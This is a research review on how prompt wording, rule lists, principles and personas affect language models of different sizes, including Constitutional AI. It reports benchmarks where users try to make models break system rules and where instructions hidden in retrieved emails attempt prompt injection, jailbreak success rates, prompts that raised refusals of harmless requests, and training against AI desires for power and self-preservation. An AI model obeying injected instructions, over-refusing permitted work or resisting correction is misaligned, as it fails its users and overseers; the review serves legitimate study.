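The experiment can't show which part of the prompt caused the result, because the prompt combines several instructions. It assigns an identity, bans common sense, requires steps and prescribes a label for the answer. The label might have affected the marking, since the marking program looked for it first. If an answer had neither a label nor a box around it, the program took the last number in the text, which can be the wrong one. Khan reports that the program read over 99% of answers successfully and that he checked the errors on the smaller sample by hand, so marking problems probably explain little of the result.

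There is also some doubt about which model he tested. He gives its name as gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ten months after that date. He also says he set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero, but Schepanowski and Ling (2025) say in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* that the GPT-5 models accept only a temperature of 1.

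The rule against common sense is the largest problem in applying the experiment to values, because a developer writing a rule about confidentiality wouldn't normally tell the model to ignore everything it knows about people. But a model that read a rule against sharing "anything a client has told you" as literally as "two times older" would tell the client's brother about Thursday's visit, since the visit isn't something the client told it.

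### Puzzles and short answers

Two other experiments found that stronger models gained more from detailed or restrictive instructions, which is the opposite of the Prompting Inversion.

Schepanowski and Ling gave four models 50 sliding-tile puzzles, in which the player orders eight numbered tiles by sliding them into an empty space. One prompt explained only the puzzle. Another added three worked examples, and a third used the same examples to demonstrate a search procedure. With the explanation alone, GPT-5-Thinking and the smaller GPT-5-mini each solved about 8% of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking improved to 22% with the worked examples and 30% with the search procedure. GPT-5-mini got worse with both, and more often gave up or asked for clarification.

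This interaction is within one family of models, and the evidence for it is somewhat stronger than for Khan's. The difference between the two models' responses to the search procedure has a z of at least 2.6, if we treat the samples as separate. The crossover isn't convincing, because GPT-5-mini solved only about four puzzles to begin with and at least one with each prompt, so it lost at most three. The other two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, solved one puzzle between them in the same test, too few to show any effect of the prompt.

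The two studies may disagree because they restricted the models in different ways. The rules for GSM8K kept gpt-5 from using its ordinary understanding of English. The search procedure gave GPT-5-Thinking a method that it didn't reliably use by itself and that GPT-5-mini may not have been able to carry out. If so, the effect of a detailed instruction depends on whether it supplies or removes something the model needs, and a researcher could get either interaction between detail and capability by choosing the task.

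Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested a simpler constraint, a limit on answer length. He first gave 1,485 benchmark problems to 31 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The small models did better than the large ones on 115 of the problems. He then gave those 115 to three small and four large models, with and without an instruction to be brief, such as a limit of 50 words for mathematics. With the instruction, the large models' scores rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' scores fell from 84.4% to 81.3%.

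Hakim concludes that large models make mistakes by writing too much, and that a tight length limit prevents this. Their answers became much shorter, with the median falling from 197 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 78. But the way he chose the problems could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose a large and a small model each get 80% of problems right, and any change of wording reshuffles which ones they get wrong. On the problems that only the small model got right, the large model scores 0% and the small one 100%. If the prompt is then reworded in a way that makes no real difference, both models score 80% on those problems, so the large one seems to gain 80 points and the small one to lose 20.

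Real errors are more stable than that, so the distortion would be smaller. Selection also can't explain everything, because on its own it should have reduced the small models' lead on the reading comprehension problems, which stayed at about 24 points. But the most striking results, in which the large models overtook the small ones, come from only 13 problems in mathematics and 11 in science. Testing the brevity instruction on the other 1,370 problems, or a harmless rewording on the 115, would show how much of the effect is real.

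The study shows that the effect of brevity depends on model size on a selected set of problems, but we don't know how strong this dependence is in general. Hakim calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound, since the large models he chose were especially prone to the problem. The study also doesn't establish that brevity hurts small models. Their loss of 3.1 points is only about one standard error, so the results are compatible with brevity helping large models and making no difference to small ones.

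### Stricter wording

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested whether models keep to a rule when someone wants them to do otherwise. This is closer to what a value specification has to achieve, and none of the experiments above tested it. The paper covered 32 configurations of models from ten developers, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning. In one part, the system prompt (the developer's instructions, which come before the user's message) contains a rule, and the user asks the model to break it. For instance, the rule might ban the word "example" and the user might ask the model to say it.

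The experiment tested each rule at three levels of strictness. The plain version just stated the rule. The reinforced version added clauses to close loopholes and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. The strictest version also prescribed the exact refusal the model should give. Across 99 scenarios, average compliance was 78.3% with the plain rule, 93.2% with the reinforced one and 85.0% with the strictest.

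| Model | Plain | Reinforced | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano (low reasoning) | 69.6% | 90.2% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5 mini (low reasoning) | 81.6% | 93.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (low reasoning) | 87.0% | 95.2% | 98.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.6% | 98.6% | 75.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 98.8% | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.4% | 98.8% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
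| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |

Reinforcing the rule improved compliance in 31 of the 32 configurations and lowered it by only 0.3 points in the other, so a developer should use the reinforced version whatever the model. The models that complied least with the plain rule gained the most percentage points (the correlation is −0.93), partly because the others had little room to improve. The order can reverse when the gain is measured as a relative reduction in violations. Reinforcement cut violations by 85% in Claude Opus 4.6, from 8.1% to 1.2%, but by only 56% in Qwen 3 235B, from 66.9% to 29.4%.

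The strictest version had opposite effects on different models. Compared with the reinforced rule, it lowered compliance in 21 configurations, raised it in 10 and left one unchanged. DeepSeek V3.1 lost more than 47 points and Qwen 3 235B gained 11. The change barely correlated with how well a model had complied with the plain rule (0.10). Compliance isn't the same as capability, which McCauley and colleagues didn't measure separately, but these results suggest the models differ for reasons that a single scale doesn't capture.

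Within model families, the effect of the strictest version may depend more systematically on model size. GPT-5 nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the table, did far worse with the strictest version, while the larger GPT-5 models did slightly better with it. Among the Claude 4.5 models, Haiku, the smallest, lost the most, though Opus lost more than Sonnet. Two Gemma models of 26 and 31 billion parameters lost about the same amount. If the GPT-5 pattern is real, it is a crossover in the opposite direction from Khan's, because the most prescriptive wording helped the stronger models.

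The scoring makes that hard to judge. With the strictest version, a model had to both keep the rule and give the prescribed refusal, so GPT-5 nano may have avoided the banned word every time and failed because it refused in its own words. As McCauley and colleagues point out, the lower average doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often.

Another part of the benchmark hid instructions in material the model retrieved with a tool, such as an email. The prompts had three levels of strictness, from no warning about such attacks to a detailed one, and the average rate at which models resisted rose from 63.4% to 69.3% to 76.2%. Again, a model's rate without a warning didn't predict how much a warning helped. Grok 4.20 in its reasoning mode and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both resisted about 31% of the time with no warning, but with the detailed warning Grok resisted 88.9% of the time and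 Nova only 35.2%.

Grok's improvement seems to have depended largely on reasoning. Without reasoning, the same model rose only from 51.8% to 54.2% with the warning. Perhaps a model has to work out that a warning applies to the email it is reading, and reasoning lets it do so. This is an interaction between the warning and reasoning, but the warning helped in both modes, so the result gives developers no reason to leave it out.

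### How many rules a model can follow

One practical argument against rule lists is that they get longer. Stronger models generally follow a given list better. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) gave 13 models the same customer-service instructions for 600 queries. They counted 660 violations by GPT-5, 848 by the much smaller GPT-5 nano and 1,121 by the older GPT-4o. The study did not vary the form of the instructions, so it shows only differences between models.

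Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules, all of which a program could check. Five rules set the structure, including the length, the first word and the closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the share of essays that followed every rule, out of 160 essays for each combination of model and number of rules.

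| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

With 80 rules, almost none of any model's essays followed every rule. The share of perfect essays would fall as rules were added even if a model followed each rule as reliably as before. With 10 rules, 93.8% of Claude Sonnet 5's essays were perfect, which corresponds to following each rule about 99.4% of the time if failures are independent. At that rate, 77% of its essays would have been perfect with 40 rules and 60% with 80. The actual figures were 24% and zero, so the model must have followed each rule less reliably as the list grew. The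 task may have contributed, because fitting dozens of required words into a short essay is hard even for a writer who remembers them all.

More capable models seem able to follow longer lists of rules. Claude Sonnet 5 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 9 points with 10 rules, 16 with 20 and 12 with 40; beyond that, both scored zero. The gap between the models therefore depended on the number of rules, but ceiling and floor effects would produce that pattern anyway. Eliav also describes an earlier study of 20 models with up to 500 rules, in which the strongest models' performance stayed steady up to some threshold and then declined more sharply. Neither study compared a long list with a few principles, so they can't show that principles would work better once the list is too long.

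The effect of moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message had little to do with the model's capability. With 160 rules, the move raised compliance by 6.6 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 in Qwen 35B, lowered it by 8.7 in Gemini and 1.8 in Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference in Claude Sonnet 5. Formatting the rules as bullet points, plain lines, prose or a table had no consistent effect across models.

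The limit is less worrying for a value specification than for Eliav's rules, all of which applied to every essay. A published specification may contain hundreds of norms, but few of them apply to any one conversation. A model fixing a spreadsheet can ignore a rule about client confidentiality, provided it can tell which rules are relevant.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Programmers who use coding agents often keep a file of instructions that the agent reads at the start of each session. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) gave the agent a file with one easily checked rule, which was to begin every new or changed function (a self-contained piece of a program) with the comment "// @tracked". He then varied the rest of the file over 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

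None of the variations made a detectable difference. Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line file. It was 67.7% with the rule at the top of the file and 61.8% with it at the bottom, but this gap was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Splitting the instructions between several files had no clear effect. Compliance was about the same even when a second file told the agent never to put such comments inside functions (64.1%, compared to 63.7% without that file).

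These results are consistent with the collapse at 80 rules, because McMillan measured compliance with one rule, while Eliav required compliance with all of them at once. If a model follows each of 40 rules 96% of the time, it will follow all 40 in only about a fifth of its answers, but a check of any single rule will still show 96% compliance.

The task affected compliance much more than the file did. Compliance ranged from 45.1% when the agent reorganised an existing page to 84.4% when it built a button. The odds of compliance also fell during a session, by about 5.6% on average for each further function the agent wrote. McMillan noticed this decline only while analysing the data, and it varied between tasks. If it holds up, a rule that works well in a short test could work poorly in a long job.

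The evidence on capability is thin. With the same file, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the rule 54.9% of the time, less often than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 (67.7%). Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran on a newer version of the software that turned on extra reasoning by default, and that figure excludes sessions in which it asked a question instead of writing code. When McMillan moved the rule to the middle of the file and added the contradictory rule, compliance changed by less than three percentage points in both Opus models. The models complied at different rates, but there is no sign that the file's layout mattered more to one than another, although testing two layouts per model would reveal only a large difference in the effect of layout.

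McMillan also told the agents that an internal code-audit system required the comment. He never tried the rule without this explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation made the agents more likely to comply.

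## Experiments with moral principles, reasons and identities in prompts

Several groups have directly tested prompts about right and wrong, mostly with questions about stereotypes and moral dilemmas. One early result seemed to show that models below a certain size can't use a moral instruction at all.

### A threshold that moved

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can avoid bias simply because the prompt tells it to. They used dialogue models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained by reinforcement learning on people's judgements of their answers. Each model answered the same questions under three conditions. The first prompt contained only the question. The second added a request for an unbiased answer that didn't rely on stereotypes. The third kept that request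 and also had the model write out how it might avoid bias before answering. The request gave no reason and didn't define bias, so the model had to interpret the word and work out what it required.

In one test, BBQ, the model gets questions that the information given doesn't answer. For example, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. A model that picks the grandfather is probably relying on a stereotype. In another test, Winogender, the model fills in a pronoun for a worker such as a nurse, and the researchers compare its choices with the real share of women in that job. In a third test, the model has to say whether a law professor should admit a student to a class, and the researchers change only the student's race.

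Without the request, the largest model was the most biased on BBQ. The request cut its bias by about 43%, or by 84% when the model also reasoned first. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that models become able to correct themselves morally at 22 billion parameters. They think models of that size follow instructions and understand concepts such as discrimination well enough to do this.

Two of the three tests don't really show this. On BBQ, models below 22 billion parameters had almost no bias, so the request couldn't have helped them. In the admissions test, models below 52 billion parameters treated Black and white students alike with or without the request. Winogender was the only test where the small models had a bias to correct. Models of every size followed job stereotypes to a similar degree, and the request reduced this only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. The next smaller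 model had 13 billion, so the effect could start anywhere between those sizes.

The effect of the request depended on how much reinforcement learning the model had undergone, as well as on its size. With the request in its prompt, the 175-billion-parameter model was 15 percentage points less likely to admit Black students than white ones after 50 training steps. It treated the two groups equally at about 600 steps, and after 1,000 steps it was 10 points more likely to admit Black students.

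A year later, *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) tested seven open models of 355 million to 70 billion parameters on Winogender and part of BBQ. Every model with at least 3.8 billion parameters gave fairer answers when asked to. The smaller ones didn't improve, and two couldn't answer in the required format. The 3.8-billion-parameter model, Microsoft's Phi-3, did better on BBQ than a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, both with and without the request. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Phi-3's safety training.

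Neither the new figure nor the old one is a general law of scale. The seven models came from four families, and none had between 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. Better training would also likely produce a fall of this size. If the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves every 3.3 months, as *Densing Law of LLMs* estimated, a requirement of 22 billion parameters falls to under 2 billion in a year. Some minimum level of capability may still be necessary, but neither study measured capability separately from size.

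A model can also follow an instruction without understanding it. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024), Liu, Qi and colleagues gave BBQ questions to Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, over five rounds. Asking it to avoid bias raised its share of unbiased answers from 58.6% to 87.0% on questions about age, and from 69.4% to 88.1% on questions about disability. The researchers then asked it which group the stereotype in a question was about. For four of the six kinds of bias examined, the model did worse at this after correcting itself than without correction.

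Tests like BBQ may also make models look better than they are, because the moral issue is obvious. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave 14 models everyday dilemmas and either stated a person's race and gender or made the model work them out from a logic puzzle. The rate at which models turned against the person was 4.4 percentage points higher on average with the puzzle. Some small open models had the largest increases, but the effort of solving the puzzle explains most of the increase in those models, so the result could easily be mistaken for a difference in how small and large models apply a norm.

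### Spelling out the norm, or explaining it

Liu, Xue and colleagues also varied how specific the Winogender instruction was. The vaguest version asked for an answer without bias or gender stereotyping. A more specific one told the model to avoid perpetuating gender stereotypes about an occupation, and the most specific told it to use the pronoun "they". Moving from the vaguest version to the middle one noticeably improved the smaller models' scores but hardly changed the 70-billion-parameter model's score, which was already nearly perfect. Every model with at least 3.8 billion parameters scored perfectly with the most specific version.

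This fits the argument that rules help a weak model by reducing how much it has to work out for itself. But the large model had almost no room to improve, and the specific wording didn't harm it, so the results don't show less specific wording becoming better for a more capable model. The most specific instruction also gave away the answer, because the researchers counted "they" as correct. A developer can specify the answer in advance for a pronoun, but not for most questions about confidentiality.

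Asking a model to reason before it answered helped the 70-billion-parameter model on every task, but results for smaller models were mixed, and the 13-billion-parameter model did worse than with the instruction alone. Size seems to help when a model has to work out for itself how to apply a norm. However, when the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models were told to give a biased answer, they became less fair on every task, so a model that follows moral instructions well does not necessarily have good values.

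The experiment with Mistral-7B came close to comparing rules with reasons. The researchers gave the model feedback that either stated the correct answer, which was that nobody could tell, or explained why the other answers were wrong. With either kind of feedback, the model then gave unbiased answers at least 99.7% of the time on four kinds of bias. Explanations worked as well as the answer itself, even for a fairly small model, but the scores were so high that the test couldn't have detected an advantage for either.

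None of these experiments gave small and large models the same instruction with and without a reason, so they can't show whether reasons help strong models more.

### Principles against a plain question

*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani et al., 2026) compared ten kinds of prompt on four commercial and open models. Two are based on principles. The "value-grounded" prompt lists ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence and security, and has the model analyse the case through them and then through care ethics, which stresses empathy and relationships. The "first-principles" prompt has the model break the case into facts, relate them to a value and draw a conclusion. A role prompt describes the model as a reasonable adult or an ethics professor, depending on the test, and another prompt gives five worked examples with short explanations.

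The table shows how often the models agreed with people's verdicts. ETHICS contains short everyday scenarios that are either acceptable or unacceptable. Scruples contains longer disputes from an online forum where people ask who was in the wrong, and each dispute has five possible answers.

| Test and model | Plain question | Value-grounded | First principles | Role | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
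| ETHICS: GPT-4.1 | 94.6% | 89.3% | 92.0% | 93.5% | 95.9% |
| ETHICS: Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.7% | 88.7% | 90.8% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| ETHICS: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6% | 88.3% | 91.2% | 92.3% | 91.5% |
| ETHICS: DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.7% | 87.0% | 87.1% | 88.5% | 92.4% |
| Scruples: GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 55.7% | 47.0% | 59.6% | 56.8% |
| Scruples: Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6% | 60.7% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 65.6% |
| Scruples: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.8% | 37.1% | 49.3% | 45.6% | 60.0% |
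| Scruples: DeepSeek-V3.1 | 49.3% | 57.1% | 59.0% | 57.2% | 53.0% |

On ETHICS, all four models scored lower with either principle prompt than with the plain question. DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the lowest score on the plain question, lost the least. If that pattern is real, principles reduce stronger models' scores more, the reverse of what the case for reasoned principles predicts. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers ran the value-grounded prompt on only 300 scenarios per model. That prompt lowered GPT-4.1's score by 4.6 points more than DeepSeek's, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors.

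The pattern disappears on Scruples, where the principle prompts beat the plain question in every case except first principles with GPT-4.1 (seven of eight). Gemini, which did by far the worst with the plain question, gained the most from first principles and the least from the value-grounded prompt. The four models are also too close in capability for the results to show much about weak and strong ones.

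The effect of thinking through principles depended more on the difficulty of the test than on the model. It lowered models' agreement with people where they already agreed more than 87% of the time, and usually raised it where they agreed about half the time or less. This resembles the expertise reversal effect, which also depends on the task. Part of the pattern arises because a score of 94% can fall much further than it can rise.

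Both principle prompts name values without explaining why any of them matters, unlike the reasoned principles a developer would write. Both also put "conformity" at the centre, which is an odd choice for a moral adviser. When Thomas and colleagues replaced it with "self-direction" for Claude on Scruples, the value-grounded score fell from 60.7% to 54.1%, slightly below the score for the plain question. The principle prompts also made the models write far more, and the program that read their answers may have misread some of the longer ones.

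The same prompts had larger effects on jailbreaks, which are messages that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. The value-grounded prompt cut the success rate of jailbreaks against DeepSeek from 69% to 11%, but it also raised DeepSeek's refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 31%. A role prompt that described DeepSeek as a careful, safety-conscious assistant cut jailbreak success to 21% and raised refusals of harmless requests to 9%. Neither prompt changed Claude's results much, and jailbreaks succeeded against it only 10% of the time without them. In GPT-4.1, putting "hedonism" in place of "conformity" made almost no difference to the success rate (30% against 31%), so the model may have responded to being asked to deliberate rather than to the value itself.

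*Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025), which introduced the two principle prompts, reported more favourable results. It tested 12 open models with 3 billion to 123 billion parameters on four sets of moral questions and found that principles improved accuracy. Small and medium-sized models improved more than large ones, which narrowed the gap between them. Together with the ETHICS results, this suggests that structured moral reasoning may help weaker models most, perhaps because stronger ones already do something similar unprompted. The two studies used tests and models that were too different for us to infer a crossover from their combined results.

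### The style of a moral argument

In the 1950s the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began sorting people's moral reasoning into six stages, from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying universal principles. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models answer six classic dilemmas, such as whether to steal a drug to save a life, and used another model to sort the answers into these stages. Each model answered under three prompts: a plain question, a request to reason step by step, and a request to answer as a moral philosopher.

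Larger models tended to score at higher stages (a rank correlation of 0.52), although the gain levelled off at around 70 billion parameters. With only 13 models, this correlation could be due to chance (two-sided p of about 0.07). The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.15). The average stage was 5.20 with the plain question and 5.61 with the philosopher role. That gap isn't trivial, since the models' averages ranged only from 5.00 to 6.00, and a larger study might well find a real effect.

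About 86% of the models' answers were already at stages 5 and 6, the highest on the scale, compared with roughly 20% of people's answers. Even the smallest model averaged 5.17. Scores therefore had little room to rise, even if a prompt improved a model's reasoning.

The scale also measures how a model argues, not what it does. Some models justified their choices with universal principles but chose the option that a lower stage would favour. This was most common in mid-sized models and least common in the largest ones trained for reasoning. A developer who judged prompts by the quality of the model's explanations could therefore choose the wrong one, particularly for a mid-sized model.

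### Personas in small and large models

If the effect of identity framings depends on how well a model knows different kinds of people, larger models should respond to them more. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) tested this with 15 models from six families in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. Each model answered a 30-item questionnaire about moral values as each of 100 characters, repeating every question ten times per character. The researchers measured how consistent a model's answers were when it repeated a question as the same character, and how much its average answers changed between characters.

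A model's family, meaning which company made it, accounted for 96% of the variation between models in how consistently they answered, and size had no visible effect. On a scale from 0 to 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5's repeated answers typically varied by about 0.01 points and Grok 4's by about 0.3. Costa and colleagues take these results as a sign that post-training determines how steadily a model keeps to a character's values.

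Sensitivity to the character varied much less. The most sensitive model changed its answers only 1.6 times as much as the least sensitive one. Within a family, each step up in size raised sensitivity by 0.056 points, with a standard error of 0.035 (p = 0.15). This increase of roughly 5% to 8% is in the direction expected from the argument, but it could easily be due to chance. One of the steps compared two versions of the same DeepSeek model rather than models of different sizes.

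A larger change isn't necessarily better, either. The questionnaire has no right answers, so a model whose answers change a lot may understand the characters well or may be exaggerating them. A developer who wants a discreet adviser needs the model to keep confidences in that role, whatever the size of the change.

Studies of expert roles mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so their questions do have right answers. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models, a small, medium and large one from each of three families, expert roles such as "an expert in math" on 27 tasks. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. A model's size didn't determine how the role affected it. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters never did significantly worse when the expert matched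 the question, but Gemma 2 with 27 billion did worse on 22% of tasks and better on 11% when it played a very specialised expert.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that details that should have been irrelevant, such as a persona's name or favourite colour, lowered some scores by almost 30 percentage points. They tried several remedies, which worked only on the largest models. This is one of the clearer differences by size in the research on personas. An identity such as "adviser of the old school" also brings in many irrelevant details, and the result suggests that a developer can correct the side effects of such a framing in a strong model but may have to avoid the framing in a weak one.

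How a model was trained to follow instructions may matter more than its size. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) compared six models. When given an expert persona, the models tuned most heavily to follow system prompts gained the most on safety tests and lost the most accuracy on a general knowledge test. Longer persona descriptions also brought larger safety gains. Because the same persona can make a model both safer and less accurate, results from a study that measured only one of these effects would be misleading for some purposes.

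The average benefit of expert roles seems small. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions and found little overall difference in quality, although the roles did change the style of the answers. The roles helped most with advice, in fields such as medicine and psychology, but the models that judged the answers may simply have preferred professional language. The study also covered too few models to compare small ones with large ones.

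All of these prompts ask a model to play a role for one conversation, which may work quite differently from training an identity into it.

### "Be a voter"

Psychologists have tested whether appealing to an identity influences people's behavior more than an instruction to do the same thing. Bryan, Walton, Rogers and Dweck (2011), in *Motivating Voter Turnout by Invoking the Self*, gave Americans a short survey just before an election. Some were asked how important it was to them "to vote", and others how important it was "to be a voter". In two experiments, each with fewer than 250 people, turnout was 11 to 14 percentage points higher among those asked about being a voter. The researchers attributed this to people wanting to see themselves as voters.

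Gerber, Huber, Biggers and Hendry (2016) repeated the experiment with a far larger sample in *A Field Experiment Shows That Subtle Linguistic Cues Might Not Affect Voter Behavior*. The two wordings had about the same effect, and both seemed to work less well than a much shorter message that simply encouraged people to vote.

Bryan, Walton and Dweck replied that this wasn't a fair test because Gerber's team had used primary elections that attracted little interest, and people may not want to identify as voters in such elections. Gerber, Huber and Fang (2018) then ran another large experiment in elections chosen to meet this objection, and again found no effect. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) answered in *Replicator Degrees of Freedom Allow Publication of Misleading Failures to Replicate* that the effect had replicated, but that choices in the design and analysis had hidden it.

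The effect could be real and depend on the election. But that explanation, like the claims about subgroups of students, needs a prediction made in advance. The original estimate was also surprisingly large for a change of a few words, and both samples were small.

The voting experiments were better designed than most persona studies in one respect, because their two wordings referred to the same act. A persona such as "ethics professor" also specifies what the model knows and how it talks, so any benefit could come from those details rather than from the identity itself. A study of the confidentiality norm could follow the voting experiments more closely by comparing "Keep clients' secrets" with "Be an adviser who keeps clients' secrets" in models of several sizes.

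## Training on specific or general principles at several model sizes

The best-known way to train a model on written principles is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. It usually involves several models, so the model that reads the principles can be much larger than the one being trained.

### How Constitutional AI works

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would assist with nearly any request, and wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm. One principle was that the model should prefer what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

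In the first stage, the model corrects its own answers. Suppose a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. When prompted to identify anything harmful in its answer, the model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. It is then prompted to rewrite the answer, and it advises against the idea. Bai's team repeated this cycle four times per question, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and some ordinary helpful ones.

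The second stage has four steps:

1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a question that invites a harmful response.
2. A feedback model reads the question, both answers and one randomly drawn principle, and estimates how likely each answer is to be the better one.
3. The developers train a preference model on many of these judgements. It learns to give any answer a score, and it never sees the principle.
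4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that it writes answers the preference model scores highly.

If the preference model gives two answers the scores s₁ and s₂, its implied probability that the first is better is σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ is the same S-shaped function as before. Training moves this probability towards the feedback model's estimate. If that estimate is 80%, s₁ should end up about 1.4 higher than s₂.

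The feedback model reads the principles, and the preference model and the assistant learn from its judgments of answers. Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 pairs of answers and found that larger models were better at picking the more helpful, honest and harmless one. Reasoning step by step before choosing significantly improved the larger models' performance.

By contrast, criticising an answer before rewriting it helped small models more than large ones. It made small models' rewrites less harmful, while large models did about equally well without it. Rewrites with a critique were never worse than those without one, so a developer could use critiques at every size. Whether an intermediate step helps weak or strong models more seems to depend on the task, as it did in the prompting experiments.

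### The number of principles

Bai and colleagues also varied how many principles the model drew on when it rewrote its answers. This had no significant effect on the harmlessness of the rewritten answers, which they measured before training any model on them. The result is limited evidence that a short list works as well as a long one, because many of the 16 principles were similar statements about harm in general, so using more of them added little content. In the second stage, drawing on 16 principles instead of one seemed to make the preference model more robust, though this was a qualitative impression.

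Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 58 principles from an Anthropic constitution and another on 15 of those principles, selected statistically to avoid redundancy. For each principle, a third copy judged whether each trained model's answers were better than those of a baseline model without this training. The two trained models won 45.5% and 45.9% of the comparisons on average. Both figures are below 50%, so by this measure the training slightly reduced compliance with the principles.

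The training looked more effective on standard safety tests. The baseline scored 44.7% on resistance to jailbreaks, the model with 58 principles 58.0% and the model with 15 principles 67.9%. The model with 58 principles was very slightly better at refusing misuse (70.0% against 68.8%). Removing three quarters of the principles therefore did little harm and may have helped, at least in a model of this size.

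### Five traits and the good of humanity

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct early test of differently worded principles on models of several sizes, in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They targeted five traits that chatbots sometimes express: desires for power, self-preservation, self-replication and risk, and an insistence on having an identity of their own.

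Each trait had four specific principles. One was to choose the answer that "indicates less of a desire for power and control". The nine general principles were only about what is best for humanity. One was to choose the answer that a person who deeply loves humanity would prefer. Neither set includes reasons, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help. Later studies tested that.

Some of the specific principles also conflict. One favours answers that show more belief in the continuity of identity, while another favours answers that don't imply an AI has a persistent identity. A third favours answers that fit the views of Derek Parfit, a philosopher who argued that personal identity matters less than people think.

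A 6.4-billion-parameter model wrote two answers to each of nearly 99,000 questions about the five traits. A 175-billion-parameter feedback model chose between each pair of answers, once using the specific principles and once using the general ones. The researchers then trained preference models of five sizes on each set of choices.

They tested the preference models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions. Most questions asked whether the assistant would make a particular statement, such as that it ought to shape politics to serve its own goals. A model was right if it scored the harmless answer above the risky one, so guessing would usually give 50% accuracy.

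| Size of preference model | Specific principles | General principles |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 to 22 billion | No consistent improvement with size | Not effective |
| 52 billion | Reasonably good on desire for power and risk-taking, but behind on most other traits | Not effective |
| 175 billion | Much better than at 52 billion | Much better than at 52 billion, and slightly behind the specific principles on average |

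Kundu and colleagues write that the general principles "appear to be effective only at 175B", but most of this pattern is a threshold that both kinds of principle share, since the specific principles also produced a jump between 52 and 175 billion parameters. This makes the result weaker evidence that only strong models can learn from general values. The specific principles were ahead at 52 billion on the simpler traits and still slightly ahead at 175 billion.

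This is what we would expect if general principles were just somewhat harder to learn from. Suppose a preference model's score is

50% + 50% × σ(2(C − D)),

where C is its capability and D is the difficulty of learning from the principles, which we can set at 3 for specific principles and 4 for general ones. These numbers are invented. A model with C = 1 scores barely above 50% with either kind. One with C = 3.5 scores 87% with specific principles and 63% with general ones, and one with C = 6 scores over 99% with both. The advantage of specific principles grows and then shrinks, which is an interaction, but the curves never cross. If these nine tests were all that mattered, a developer should use specific principles at every size.

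The position of the threshold is also uncertain, because there was only one preference model for each size and set of training data, and none between 52 and 175 billion parameters. The scoring may have made the jump look sharper, because it records only which answer got the higher score. If many questions in a test are alike, a small shift in the scores can change the result on all of them at once.

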